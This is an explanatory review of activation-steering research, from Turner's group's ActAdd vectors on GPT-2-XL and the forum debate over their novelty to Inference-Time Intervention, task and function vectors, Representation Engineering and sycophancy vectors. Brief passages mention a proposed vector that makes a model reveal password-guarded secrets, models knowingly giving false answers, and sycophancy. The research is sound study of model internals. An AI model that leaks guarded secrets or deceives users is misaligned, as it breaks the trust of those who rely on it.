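Turner and colleagues also tried adding only part of a wedding vector, starting with the first 10% of its 1,600 entries and increasing the share. The number of wedding-related words rose fairly smoothly as they included more entries, although they had expected a truncated vector to point in a useless direction. Most prompts needed at least 60% of the entries, and for one prompt the first 70% worked better than the whole vector. Later work on refusal vectors, described above, also found that most entries could be removed.

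### Is activation addition only prompting?

A sceptic could say that adding the activations for "wedding" is a roundabout way of putting the word in the prompt. The two are related, because prompting is a special case of activation addition. If every position starts as a vector of zeros, adding the embeddings of a text before the first layer with a coefficient of 1 makes the model do exactly what it does when it reads that text.

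ActAdd allows other layers and other coefficients, and it adds to positions that already hold a word. No text can produce the result of adding three times "wedding" and subtracting three times a space at the position of "I". This proves only that the inputs differ, and GPT-2 might still process the added vector much as it processes an extra word. Its odd predictions at the end of "I went up to my friend and said" suggest that it does something similar at the altered positions.

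Turner and colleagues ran two experiments on this question. The first tested whether the words alone produce the effect or the layers before the injection layer contribute. They took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, multiplied it by ten, and added it at layer 20. The text was hardly angrier than usual. When they used the activations from just before layer 2 instead, some continuations became angry and others stayed friendly. Scaling these early activations up by 2.9, to match the length of the usual steering vector, strengthened the effect, but it was still weaker than the usual vector's. Most of the anger therefore comes from what layers 0 to 19 compute from the word.

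The second experiment compared adding a vector with putting the word itself in the prompt. The vector was again "weddings" minus a space, added before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1. For the comparison, the unmodified model received each sentence with the word "weddings" in front of it. The table gives the perplexity ratios.

| | Wedding sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added at layer 16 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
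| Word placed before the sentence | 0.890 | 1.132 |

On wedding sentences, the extra word and the vector had almost the same effect. On unrelated sentences, the extra word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it about the same. If the vector had worked like an extra word, it should have raised perplexity by a similar amount.

The experiment shows that ActAdd differs from inserting a word, but not that it works better than a well-written prompt. Putting "weddings" before a sentence about shipping makes strange text, and nobody who wanted GPT-2 to discuss weddings would write such a prompt. The team acknowledged that an instruction to talk about weddings a lot would be a better prompt, but they did not test one.

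Turner and colleagues argue against the word-insertion view partly on the grounds that both prompts in a pair can mention weddings and still steer the model towards weddings, so the method must work on something above the level of words. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the words in the pair they demonstrated do not line up. "Weddings" is the fourth word of "I talk about weddings constantly" and the sixth word of "I do not talk about weddings constantly", so the subtraction adds the activation on "weddings" at one position and removes it at another. A pair they mention as an illustration, "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings", would be a cleaner test because its words do line up.

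### What did not work

The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French and did not find one. The vector for "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" still produced English sentences, in which an "appelle" was a kind of mare.

Conditional instructions also failed. The team took the difference between a prompt about following the word "goose" with a special scream and the prompt "I can say goose", and added it to a passage about birds in New York's parks. The model produced a string of half-finished phrases and screams. A vector could get the model to mention some of the prompt's content, but not to follow a rule when its condition was met.

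Slight rewordings of the Eiffel Tower prompt pair worked much less well, and the team could not explain why. They sometimes got two vectors to work together, such as a love vector at layer 6 and a wedding vector at layer 15, but tested this only briefly.

Turner and colleagues also tried some of their vectors on other models. On GPT-J, which has six billion weights, the wedding vector behaved much as it had on GPT-2-XL. They tried five vectors on Llama-1-13B, Meta's model from early 2023. The vectors for love and praise worked, but those for anger, for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome and for not talking about people getting hurt failed. All five used the same layers and coefficients as on GPT-2-XL. A new search might have made some of the failed ones work, but the results show that settings don't carry over reliably.

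### Larger tests

In August 2023 Turner and colleagues turned the work into a paper, which they expanded in later versions. They repeated the perplexity test on 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The higher the share of wedding-related words in a document, the more the wedding vector improved GPT-2-XL's predictions. In a sample of 500 documents, the vector made the word "bride" about five times as likely on average. It also roughly doubled the probability of the unrelated tokens "OG" and "08", which the team suspect overlap with weddings in the model's activations.

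In a test of how often steering changes the topic, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times for each injection layer, with 40 tokens per continuation. A continuation counted as a success if it contained any of nine wedding-related words, such as "marry" or "honeymoon". At layer 6, the best layer, more than 90% succeeded, compared with about 2% without steering.

That is a large effect, but it comes from one topic and one prompt, and a continuation needs only one matching word to count. The set-up also seems to matter. In the earlier test of positions, the singular "wedding" at the same layer, with the same coefficient and prompt, produced an average of 0.70 wedding-related words per continuation, so at most 70% of those continuations can have contained one. Layer 6 is also among the early layers where the first perplexity test showed damage to unrelated text,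 so the layer with the highest success rate is probably not the one with the fewest side effects.

Turner and colleagues checked for side effects on knowledge with ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 factual sentences with the last word missing. For example, the model should complete "A salad spinner is used to remove" with "water". The wedding vector made almost no difference to how often the right word was among the model's top predictions, which rules out gross damage to recall. But the test covers only one word at a time, so it provides little evidence about the quality of longer text. They considered GPT-2-XL too weak to test any effect on reasoning.

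### Toxicity, sentiment and the claim to be state of the art

In the October 2024 version of the paper, Turner and colleagues compared ActAdd with other control methods on two newer Meta models, OPT-6.7B (2022) and Llama-3-8B (2024). They used the difference between "love" and "hate" to reduce toxicity and to turn negative text positive, and claimed state-of-the-art results on both tasks.

The vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 on OPT, about a sixth, and from 0.114 to 0.108 on Llama 3, about a twentieth. Both reductions were statistically significant, with little loss of fluency or relevance. On OPT, the vector also did far better than the prompt described earlier, which had made the output more toxic. The effect on Llama 3 is small, though, and a reader may not notice a change of 0.006 in the average score.

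The effect on sentiment was larger, but so was the loss of fluency and relevance. The table shows the share of negative texts that each method turned positive. The unsteered figures are derived from the gains of 21 and 25 percentage points that Turner and colleagues report. PREADD is a rival method that changes the output probabilities by comparing the model's predictions with and without an added prefix.

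| Method | Base model | Share turned positive |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | OPT | about 0.35 |
| ActAdd | OPT | 0.564 |
| PREADD | OPT | 0.624 |
| Unsteered | Llama 3 | about 0.42 |
| ActAdd | Llama 3 | 0.669 |

ActAdd has the highest score in the table, but only on Llama 3. On OPT, the model tested with both methods, PREADD turned more texts positive. Without steering, Llama 3 already scores about 0.07 higher than OPT, which is more than ActAdd's lead of 0.045 over PREADD. The top score may therefore come as much from the base model as from the steering method, and the paper can't separate the two because it has no result for PREADD on Llama 3.

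The comparison has other weaknesses. Turner and colleagues took the rival methods' scores from earlier work, which used different sampling settings and a different model to judge fluency. Their significance test also treats those scores as exact, although they were also estimated from samples of text. Turner and colleagues argue that the rival methods seem to have raised their main score at the expense of fluency and relevance. That may be right, but the fluency scores are hard to compare because different models produced them.

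## How the GPT-2 results were received and whether they were new

The team published its GPT-2-XL results in May 2023 on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites where many readers worry about the risks of advanced AI. The profile page of co-author lisathiergart lists the post with a score of 439 from readers' votes and 98 comments. A later post announcing the paper has a score of 105 and three comments. Many commenters on the May post praised it, and some ran their own experiments. A few objected that it presented an old idea as new.

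### Praise, and a quick revision

Thomas Kwa wrote the most enthusiastic comment, calling the work "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen" and reporting a drop of about 1% in his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. On 25 May Kwa instead ranked reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, ahead in terms of what it can get models to do. Kwa still thought that editing activations had opened up more promising directions, and kept the post in an all-time top ten.

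Kwa's main reason was that the method raises many concrete questions about a model's internals, such as how to find vectors for new behaviours and why large coefficients break the model. But Kwa doubted that a "be nice" vector would make a very capable system safe. Kwa also disliked the method's first name, "algebraic value editing", because nobody knows what a model's values are. Turner agreed and dropped the name.

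Turner was less certain than Kwa about the method's promise. Turner thought it would at worst make "superficial stylistic edits" and at best switch a model's priorities on and off while the model ran. Switching a priority this way requires that the model has already learned it, that some direction in the model's activations triggers it without much other damage, and that a pair of prompts differs mainly along that direction. Turner considered the last requirement the hard one, since nobody knows in advance which pairs meet it.

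The engineer Tristan Hume suggested a test to help tell the two outcomes apart. A researcher would instruct a model to reveal a secret only to someone who gives a password, then look for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that makes it reveal secrets in many situations. Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months.

### What readers tried

One reader questioned the claim that adding "Love" works poorly without subtracting "Hate". In a blind comparison at a coefficient of 5, this reader judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, and judged each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that the evidence for pairing came from other early tests, but had no experiment to cite offhand. The blind test had only one judge, but it weakens the case for pairing, which rested on a few samples in the post.

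Another reader explained why a wedding vector still worked after the team had removed many of its entries. If a vector's entries are of similar size and half of them are set to zero, the new vector has a cosine similarity of about √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the original, which is an angle of 45 degrees. (The reader estimated 60 degrees, noting that this was mental arithmetic.) Two random vectors with 1,600 entries are nearly always between 86 and 94 degrees apart, so the altered vector still points much closer to "wedding" than to an unrelated concept.

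The most ambitious attempt was by a reader who tried to make a French vector, which the team had failed to find in an hour. The reader took three random sentences from Wikipedia with their French translations, divided each into matching phrases, and built mixed sentences that begin in English and switch to French at successive points. For each mixed sentence, the reader subtracted the activations on the English original from those on the mixed sentence, then summed the differences to get the vector. With this vector added, GPT-2-small began writing something that looked like French but was mostly nonsense. The model's weak French seems to be part of the problem, because without steering it continued a real French prompt in a mix of French and Spanish.

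The team tried the same vector on GPT-2-XL. At layer 6 it scattered a few French words through damaged text, at layer 16 it made the model mention French, and at layer 20 it made the model switch to French fairly quickly. But the reader's code made 56 additions, each with a coefficient of 1, so the total was very large. The method still worked when each addition was scaled to 0.8, but not at 0.5. The team estimated that at this size the vector supplied more than 90% of the content at the positions it changed, which would largely overwrite the prompt. Turner called the approach promising but noted that nobody had yet shown a model switching to fluent French and still making sense. The reader then found that on GPT-2-small, scaling each addition to between 0.2 and 5 gave French-looking text, while at 10 the model mostly repeated words like "le" and "en".

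This vector is relevant to the forecasts that Turner had collected before publishing. Martin Randall had turned them into markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. The team's results settled some of the questions, since it had found a love vector but no French one. After the reader's experiment, another commenter said that truth-telling was the only one of four proposed vectors that nobody had found. A market on how the method would work in larger models was still open after publication, although the team told readers that it worked about as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on Llama, as on GPT-2-XL, or slightly better.

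One commenter welcomed the markets as a way to establish beforehand whether a result is obvious. But the markets record what forum readers expected, and a result can surprise those readers even if researchers in another field have known something similar for years.

A commenter reported that a reading group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had discussed the work, and that people were confused about why it was not available as a preprint. Later, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* used the post's exact method as a baseline. The interpretability team tried to improve the "Anger" vector by passing it through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. The team found no directly applicable measure in the original post for comparing the two versions, so it chose its own measure of how much steering damages the model.

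### What the team claimed and what the critics answered

The team acknowledged in the post that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream, but claimed to be the first to do so "without using machine optimization" to find the vectors. Elsewhere, it called activation additions "a new way of interacting with LLMs" (large language models), without that qualification.

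The dispute began when a commenter, Dan H, asked for a fuller account of related work, particularly task arithmetic, which adds differences between weights. Dan H had at first seen only two related papers because of an ambiguous break in the formatting. The moderator Oliver Habryka counted around ten, and Turner said there were 14. Turner then moved citations out of the footnotes and added headings. Dan H still wanted to know how much the comparison with task arithmetic mattered, and whether the forum could recognise relevant progress that appeared elsewhere. Kwa, whose praise had prompted that question, read the task arithmetic paper and was "very impressed by it as well".

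jsteinhardt made the fullest case against the novelty claim, after first saying that the post was more thorough than nearly everything else on the site. Any such method has to find a direction, by learning or by averaging. It has to change either weights or activations, and it has to work on images or on language. jsteinhardt saw all the combinations as variations on a single idea and concluded that the team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested it.

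The claim about images is the easiest to support. Larsen's and White's groups averaged latent vectors, and Upchurch's group subtracted activations inside a frozen network, seven years before the GPT-2 post. The GPT-2 team cited all three and conceded that there was "a ton of prior work" on generative models. It replied that GPT-2-XL is a language model and that a single pair of prompts had replaced the average over a labelled dataset. These are real differences in where the arithmetic works and how little data it needs, but the arithmetic itself was not new.

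jsteinhardt expected, but was not sure, that someone had already modified a language model's activations for controlled generation. The Plug and Play Language Model had done so in 2019, and Subramani's group had added vectors to GPT-2 in 2022. The post discusses both. Both use gradient descent, so neither contradicts the team's narrower claim.

Another reader found a better counterexample to the team's claim to be first without optimisation. In 2022, Geva and colleagues reduced GPT-2's toxicity without an optimiser by setting the activations of ten hand-picked neurons, which amounts to adding multiples of those neurons' value vectors. The expert units that Suau and colleagues used in 2020 are a similar case. The claim therefore holds only if changes to single neurons don't count as added vectors. The team could more defensibly claim to have shown how far the difference between two short,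 handwritten prompts can steer a language model's open-ended text.

On task arithmetic, jsteinhardt argued that ideas that work on weights usually work on activations too. Turner replied that task vectors require fine-tuning, and another commenter pointed out that activation differences need only forward passes on a tiny amount of text, while fine-tuning needs many backward passes on a lot of it. Dan H accepted that activation differences were more efficient but asked whether they performed worse. The other commenter agreed that a direct comparison, for example on toxicity, would be a sensible experiment.

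Turner also hoped that steering could change properties of a model that fine-tuning cannot. Training a model to produce nice-seeming words might teach it to produce them only in the training situations, whereas a vector might activate a motive the model already has. The GPT-2 experiments did not test this conjecture. The efficiency argument holds without an experiment, because two forward passes take less compute than a fine-tuning run.

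### Averaging as one step of gradient descent

The last premise is jsteinhardt's argument that simple averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent". If that is right, avoiding optimisation is a smaller advance than it sounds. The two are exactly the same in one simple case.

Take a logistic-regression probe, which estimates the probability that an activation vector x comes from a text with the property:

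p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Let y be 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others. Training lowers the average of −log p over the first kind and −log(1 − p) over the second. One gradient step of size η changes the weights by

Δw = η × average of (y − p)x

Suppose that w and b start at zero. The probe then gives p = 1/2 for every example, so y − p is 1/2 for a positive example and −1/2 for a negative one. If each class makes up half of the data, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means, the step gives

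w = η(½·½·μ₊ − ½·½·μ₋) = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The new weights are a quarter of the difference of the means, multiplied by the step size. For example, let the positives be (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the negatives (0, 1) and (0, 3). Their means are (2, 1) and (0, 2), which differ by (2, −1). With η = 1, one step gives (0.5, −0.25).

Balance matters here as it did for White's smile vector, though for a different reason. If three quarters of the examples are positive, the first step gives (3/8)μ₊ − (1/8)μ₋ instead. This no longer cancels what the two classes have in common. Setting b beforehand, so that p equals the share of positives π, restores the result:

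w = ηπ(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)

That covers finding the direction. To steer with the probe, a researcher can ask how the activation h should change to raise log p. If the probe reads the same layer that the researcher edits, the gradient is

∂ log p/∂h = (1 − p)w

The gradient points in the same direction for every h, and only its length changes. With w = (0.5, −0.25) and b = 0, it is about (0.219, −0.109) at h = (1, 1) and (0.074, −0.037) at h = (3, −1), both multiples of (2, −1). Taking more steps moves h further along the same line. If each step is scaled to a fixed length, as in the Plug and Play Language Model's sentiment experiments, the total change is the same vector for every h.

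Together, the two results imply that training a linear probe for one step and then following its gradient adds a multiple of μ₊ − μ₋ to the activations. This is the steering formula with an attribute vector, so the premise is exactly right in this case.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

It fails first when the probe trains for longer. A straight line can separate the four example points, so without a penalty on large weights, w keeps growing and its direction approaches the perpendicular to the boundary with the widest margin. The nearest points of the two classes are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which differ only in their first entry, so that direction is (1, 0). It is 27 degrees away from (2, −1) and ignores the second entry. Separable data are common in practice because activations usually have thousands of entries and researchers often have far fewer examples.

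The difference between the two directions can matter, as in the earlier example where a perfect probe changed an unrelated property and the difference of averages didn't. A vector fitted directly to a model's output can differ even more, as Meral and colleagues showed in experiments with image generators.

The equivalence also fails when the classifier reads a later layer than the one being edited. The Plug and Play Language Model's sentiment classifier reads GPT-2's last layer, while the method edits keys and values throughout the network. The gradient has to pass back through all the layers in between. Writing J for the matrix that describes how small changes in h alter the last layer's activations, it becomes

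∂ log p/∂h = (1 − p)Jᵀw

J depends on h because the layers in between are not linear. Suppose they multiply the two entries of h together and the classifier scores the product. The gradient then points along (h₂, h₁), which is (1, 1) at h = (1, 1) and (−1, 3) at h = (3, −1). These directions are 63 degrees apart, so no fixed vector can be the right step for both inputs. The Plug and Play Language Model therefore has to compute a new change for every token, which lets it adapt to the text in a way that a stored vector can't.

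The formula still holds for a single pair of prompts, but it means very little. One step on two examples gives a quarter of their difference, and training to the end gives the same direction, because the widest boundary between two points is perpendicular to the line that joins them. With only one pair, however, incidental differences between the prompts don't average out. A probe trained only on "Love" and "Hate" could separate them by their spelling or number of tokens as easily as by their meaning. At the second position that ActAdd changes, the pair is a space and "ate". Calling the difference a gradient step therefore gives no reason to expect that adding it will make text more loving.

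Turner thanked jsteinhardt and expected the comment to improve the post and the coming paper. In the post, the team had valued avoiding optimisation partly because it allows fast experiments. They also argued that an optimiser can construct a vector that works whatever the model's structure, whereas a plain difference of activations works only if the model already contains suitable structure. The derivation doesn't undermine either argument, but it shows that the team's way of finding a direction is closely related to training a probe. The novelty is therefore more in how well such a crude estimate works than in the estimate itself.

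### From forum post to conference paper

When asked about a preprint, the team said it was preparing a paper with Gavin Leech, then at the University of Bristol. The work went through several versions over the next two years.

| Version | Title | Main models | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, May 2023 | *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* | GPT-2-XL | First to steer a language model with added vectors found without optimisation |
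| Preprint, August 2023 | *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* | GPT-2-XL | Control without gradient descent or a training set |
| Revised preprint, October 2024 | *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* | OPT, Llama 3, GPT-2-XL | State of the art on toxicity and on turning negative text positive |
| ICLR 2025 version | Same as October 2024 | Llama 3.1, GPT-2-XL | Useful control, but not state of the art |

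The first claim Turner and colleagues softened was that their method was new. When they announced the preprint, they called the method "unusual" in needing neither gradient descent nor training data. A summary accompanying the version for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, still has the word "first", but with a question mark after it.

As the previous section explained, ActAdd's lead over its rival PREADD on sentiment came from comparing the two on different base models. For the October 2024 ICLR version, Turner and colleagues ran the methods on the same Llama model, with the same settings and the same measure of fluency. The table shows some of the results. Lower is better for toxicity and perplexity. LMA, or language model arithmetic, combines the outputs of several models, and one variant also uses a classifier.

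| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity (toxicity) | Negative reviews turned positive | Perplexity (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.200 | 18.49 |
| ActAdd | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.349 | 29.30 |
| PREADD | 0.099 | 16.7 | 0.339 | 19.05 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 16.2 | 0.302 | 19.75 |
| LMA | 0.104 | 15.8 | 0.378 | 16.69 |
| LMA with classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.459 | 17.51 |

ActAdd's lead over PREADD on sentiment shrank from 0.045 to 0.010, and its text was much less fluent. The two methods performed almost equally on toxicity. A second toxicity test used posts from /pol/, a message board known for abusive posts. ActAdd lowered the average toxicity score there by only 6%, compared with 37% for the best method, and raised perplexity from 19.3 to 48.0.

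Turner and colleagues say they withdrew the claim because stronger methods had since appeared and because of the new test on /pol/. But FUDGE dates from 2021, and the October 2024 version already included PREADD in its comparisons. Testing all the methods on one model mattered at least as much as the appearance of new ones.

Some of the original findings held up better. The October 2024 version reported that single-word vectors made GPT-2-XL discuss their topics 5 to 20 percentage points more often, except for "art". The ICLR version, which used ten times as many texts and a newer AI judge, reported a gain of 5 to 25 points on every topic. ActAdd also turned 34.9% of negative reviews positive, compared with 24.6% for a plain prompt, although the prompt did almost no damage to fluency. The abstract's claim that the method preserves performance on unrelated tasks was weakened to say that it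 "sometimes" does.

Turner and colleagues also changed their account of earlier work. In the October 2024 version, they described the Plug and Play Language Model as an early antecedent, and placed *Inference-Time Intervention*, which Li's group had developed independently, in the same row as ActAdd in a table of steering methods. The abstract introduced "activation engineering" in that version and "a form of activation engineering" in the ICLR version. Neither version's results include the comparison with task vectors that Dan H had asked for. Turner and colleagues explain that they left out fine-tuning because they wanted to compare methods that need little or no gradient training.

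## Independent discoveries of activation steering in 2023

Turner's group was one of several that found ways to control a frozen model through its activations in 2023. In June, a group at Harvard published a method for making answers more truthful. In October, two groups extracted vectors that represent whole tasks, and a third group popularised the name "representation engineering". These groups may have made separate discoveries or the same one several times.

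### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues wanted to stop LLaMA, a model family Meta released in February 2023, from repeating popular misconceptions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that other researchers had designed to provoke such mistakes. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave Li's group 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labeled true or false.

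The smallest LLaMA has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) works as follows:

1. Run the model on every pair and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Train one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs, and rank the 1,024 heads by the probes' accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the K best heads. For each one, find the direction θ that leads from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, and the standard deviation σ of its outputs along θ.
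4. While the model writes an answer, add α·σ·θ to the output of each chosen head at every new token.

If a_h is the output of head h, and Q_h is the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream, the attention step becomes

x_new = x + Σ Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h)

where θ_h is zero for the heads that ITI leaves alone. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 by trying many settings on 81 of the questions. A shift of 15 standard deviations is far outside a head's normal range, but it affects fewer than 5% of the heads.

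TruthfulQA's main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get full marks by always replying "I have no comment". Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged the answers. The table shows the results for several directions, each at the strength that worked best. Contrast-Consistent Search is an earlier method that looks for a truth direction without labels for which statements are true.

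| Direction added to the chosen heads | Truthful × informative (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Random | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| Difference of averages | 42.3 | 28.8 |

The difference of averages raised the score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe's own direction. Probes were therefore useful for finding the right heads, but an attribute vector like White's smile vector worked best for steering them.

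ITI had larger effects on Alpaca and Vicuna, versions of LLaMA that other groups had trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%. Part of Vicuna's gain in truthfulness came from evasive answers. Its share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the published scores imply that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Multiple-choice accuracy, which doesn't depend on the judge models, rose by only about four to six points for both models.

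ITI on its own also scored lower than a prompt with worked examples. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, the prompt scored 49.5% on LLaMA, ITI 43.5%, and the two together 51.4%. Fine-tuning scored 36.1%.

Steering improved some answers and worsened others. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, LLaMA repeated the slogan about wings, while the steered model described Red Bull as a caffeinated drink marketed as an energy drink. When asked which cigarettes doctors recommend, the unsteered model correctly answered that doctors recommend stopping, but the steered model answered that they recommend the least harmful brand.

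To test whether the vectors had captured only the style of TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues applied them unchanged to two other question sets. The model had to rank a true answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose slightly on both sets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

Li and colleagues describe ITI as a way to close the gap between the information a model holds internally and the answers it gives. They measured a 40-point difference between the accuracy of their probes and that of LLaMA's own answers. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, since a probe can be right half the time by guessing between true and false, while a model that writes its own answer has no such 50% baseline.

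### Task vectors

The next two discoveries came from research on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to infer a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow" without being told to name colours. In May 2023 Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had reported in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that models solve some tasks of this kind, such as naming a country's capital, by adding to the residual stream a vector that works much like an offset between word vectors.

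Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model compresses all of its examples into one vector. Their procedure was:

1. Give the model the examples followed by an unrelated query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Store the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector θ.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and replace its activation at the arrow after layer L with θ.
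4. Let the remaining layers produce the answer.

Hendel and colleagues used an unrelated query, "Plum", in the first step to keep information about the real query, "Corn", out of the vector. If they had used "Corn", the stored activation might already have contained the answer, "Yellow".

They tried 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, choosing the best layer for each model on separate data. The procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples, while models given neither examples nor a vector got only 10% to 20% of answers right. On naming capitals, LLaMA-13B scored 86% with examples, 84% with the task vector and 17% with neither. The vector worked badly on some tasks. The smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, translated English words into Spanish correctly 76% of the time with examples but only 26% with the vector.

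Hendel and colleagues then tested whether a model relies on the vector even when it can see the examples. They gave it examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed verbs being changed to the past tense and the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model followed the vector 95% of the time. It did so 77% of the time when two letter tasks conflicted and 78% of the time when two list tasks conflicted. This is strong evidence that the vector determines the task, but only for simple tasks with one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

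### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) investigated which parts of a model carry information about the task demonstrated in a prompt. They first averaged the activation at the last token over many prompts demonstrating the same task, then added this average at one layer while the model read a prompt without examples. In GPT-J, adding the antonym average at layer 12 produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time.

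To get a better vector, they looked for the attention heads responsible. They shuffled the answers in each prompt, so that the examples no longer showed any consistent task, and ran the model. Then they replaced the output of a single head with that head's average output on the proper prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They repeated this for every head and averaged the gain over many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs, on that task, of the heads with the largest gains:

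v_task = Σ mean(a_h on prompts for the task)

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and Todd and colleagues used the top 10. For the largest Llama 2, with 5,120 heads, they used 100. They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including translation into French and forming plurals.

| Model and vector | Examples with shuffled answers | No examples |
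|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average activation of the layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions the model can answer when given ten proper examples, although Todd and colleagues report similar results without this restriction. Accuracy also varied between tasks. In a separate test without examples, GPT-J's vector for capitals worked 83.2% of the time, while its vector for the past tense worked only 19.7% of the time.

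Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a sentence about what comes to mind when thinking of a certain word, GPT-J never continued with the word's antonym, but with the antonym vector it did so 61.1% of the time. With the French vector, it completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

A function vector cannot simply be an offset between word vectors, and antonyms show why. If adding v to "hot" gave "cold" and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then

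hot + 2v = hot

so v would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in later layers instead of pointing to the answer. Their layer tests support this, since the same vector had almost no effect when they added it near the end of the network.

They also tried arithmetic on tasks. The vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list should equal

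copy the last item + name the first item's capital − copy the first item

On GPT-J, this sum gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly for the task and 32% for a prompt with ten examples. But for translating the last word into French, the same arithmetic was right only 6% of the time, compared with 45% for the prompt with examples, so only some tasks can be combined this way.

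### Representation Engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) examined many more concepts, including honesty, emotion and power-seeking. They argued that researchers should study a network's overall patterns of activation, not only single neurons and the connections between them. They used "reading" for finding a direction that tracks a concept, and "control" for using that direction to change the model's behaviour.

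To find a direction for honesty, "Representation Engineering" (Zou et al., 2023) took a general set of instructions and answers, told a chat model to be honest in one run and dishonest in another, and recorded its activations on the answers. The paper calls the first principal component of the differences between the two runs' activations a reading vector, and computing one typically took only 5 to 128 examples.

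A contrast vector is closer to ActAdd. For each new input, the model runs under two opposite instructions, and the difference between the resulting activations becomes the vector for that input. Changing one layer alters the activations in later ones, so Zou and colleagues edited layers from earliest to latest, computing each layer's vector after editing the previous one. A third method, LoRRA, trains small additions to the weight matrices so that the model's activations move in the desired direction without being edited as it runs. LoRRA uses the same vectors as training targets, but it is a form of fine-tuning rather than activation steering.

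Zou and colleagues tested all of these methods on the hardest multiple-choice task in TruthfulQA. They also tested a variant of ActAdd that takes the difference between the last-token activations of a truthful and an untruthful instruction, and report that it worked better than the original.

| Llama 2 chat model | No control | ActAdd variant | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
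| 7 billion weights | 31.0% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13 billion weights | 35.9% | 38.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

The fixed vectors added between 2.7 and 6.5 points. The contrast vector, which depends on the input, added about 17 to 18 but needs more than three times the usual computation. On the smaller model, the reading vector beat the simpler ActAdd variant by only 0.4 points, so averaging over a dataset hardly helped there.

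Another of their experiments confirms a result from ITI. They compared directions on pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. The direction from a logistic-regression probe classified the pairs best, but adding it barely changed the model's text. The difference between the two class averages did best overall across their three tests, which covered classification, steering and the effect of removing the direction.

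Zou and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models knowingly give false answers. Reading a truth direction from the largest Llama 2 model identified the right answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the standard test, which picks the answer with the highest probability. The gap shows that the activations contain information that isn't captured by the standard test, but not that the model is lying. The standard test also favors answers that are common on the internet, including popular misconceptions.

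### Sycophancy vectors, In-Context Vectors and Concept Algebra

In July 2023 Nina Rimsky began posting experiments on sycophancy, a chat model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using activation differences averaged over many pairs of examples. This work led to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, published in December by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner. The method averages the difference in the residual stream between examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, such as factual and invented answers, and adds the result at every position after the user's prompt. Like ActAdd, it subtracts one set of activations from another, but averaging over many pairs avoids ActAdd's dependence on the quirks of a single pair.

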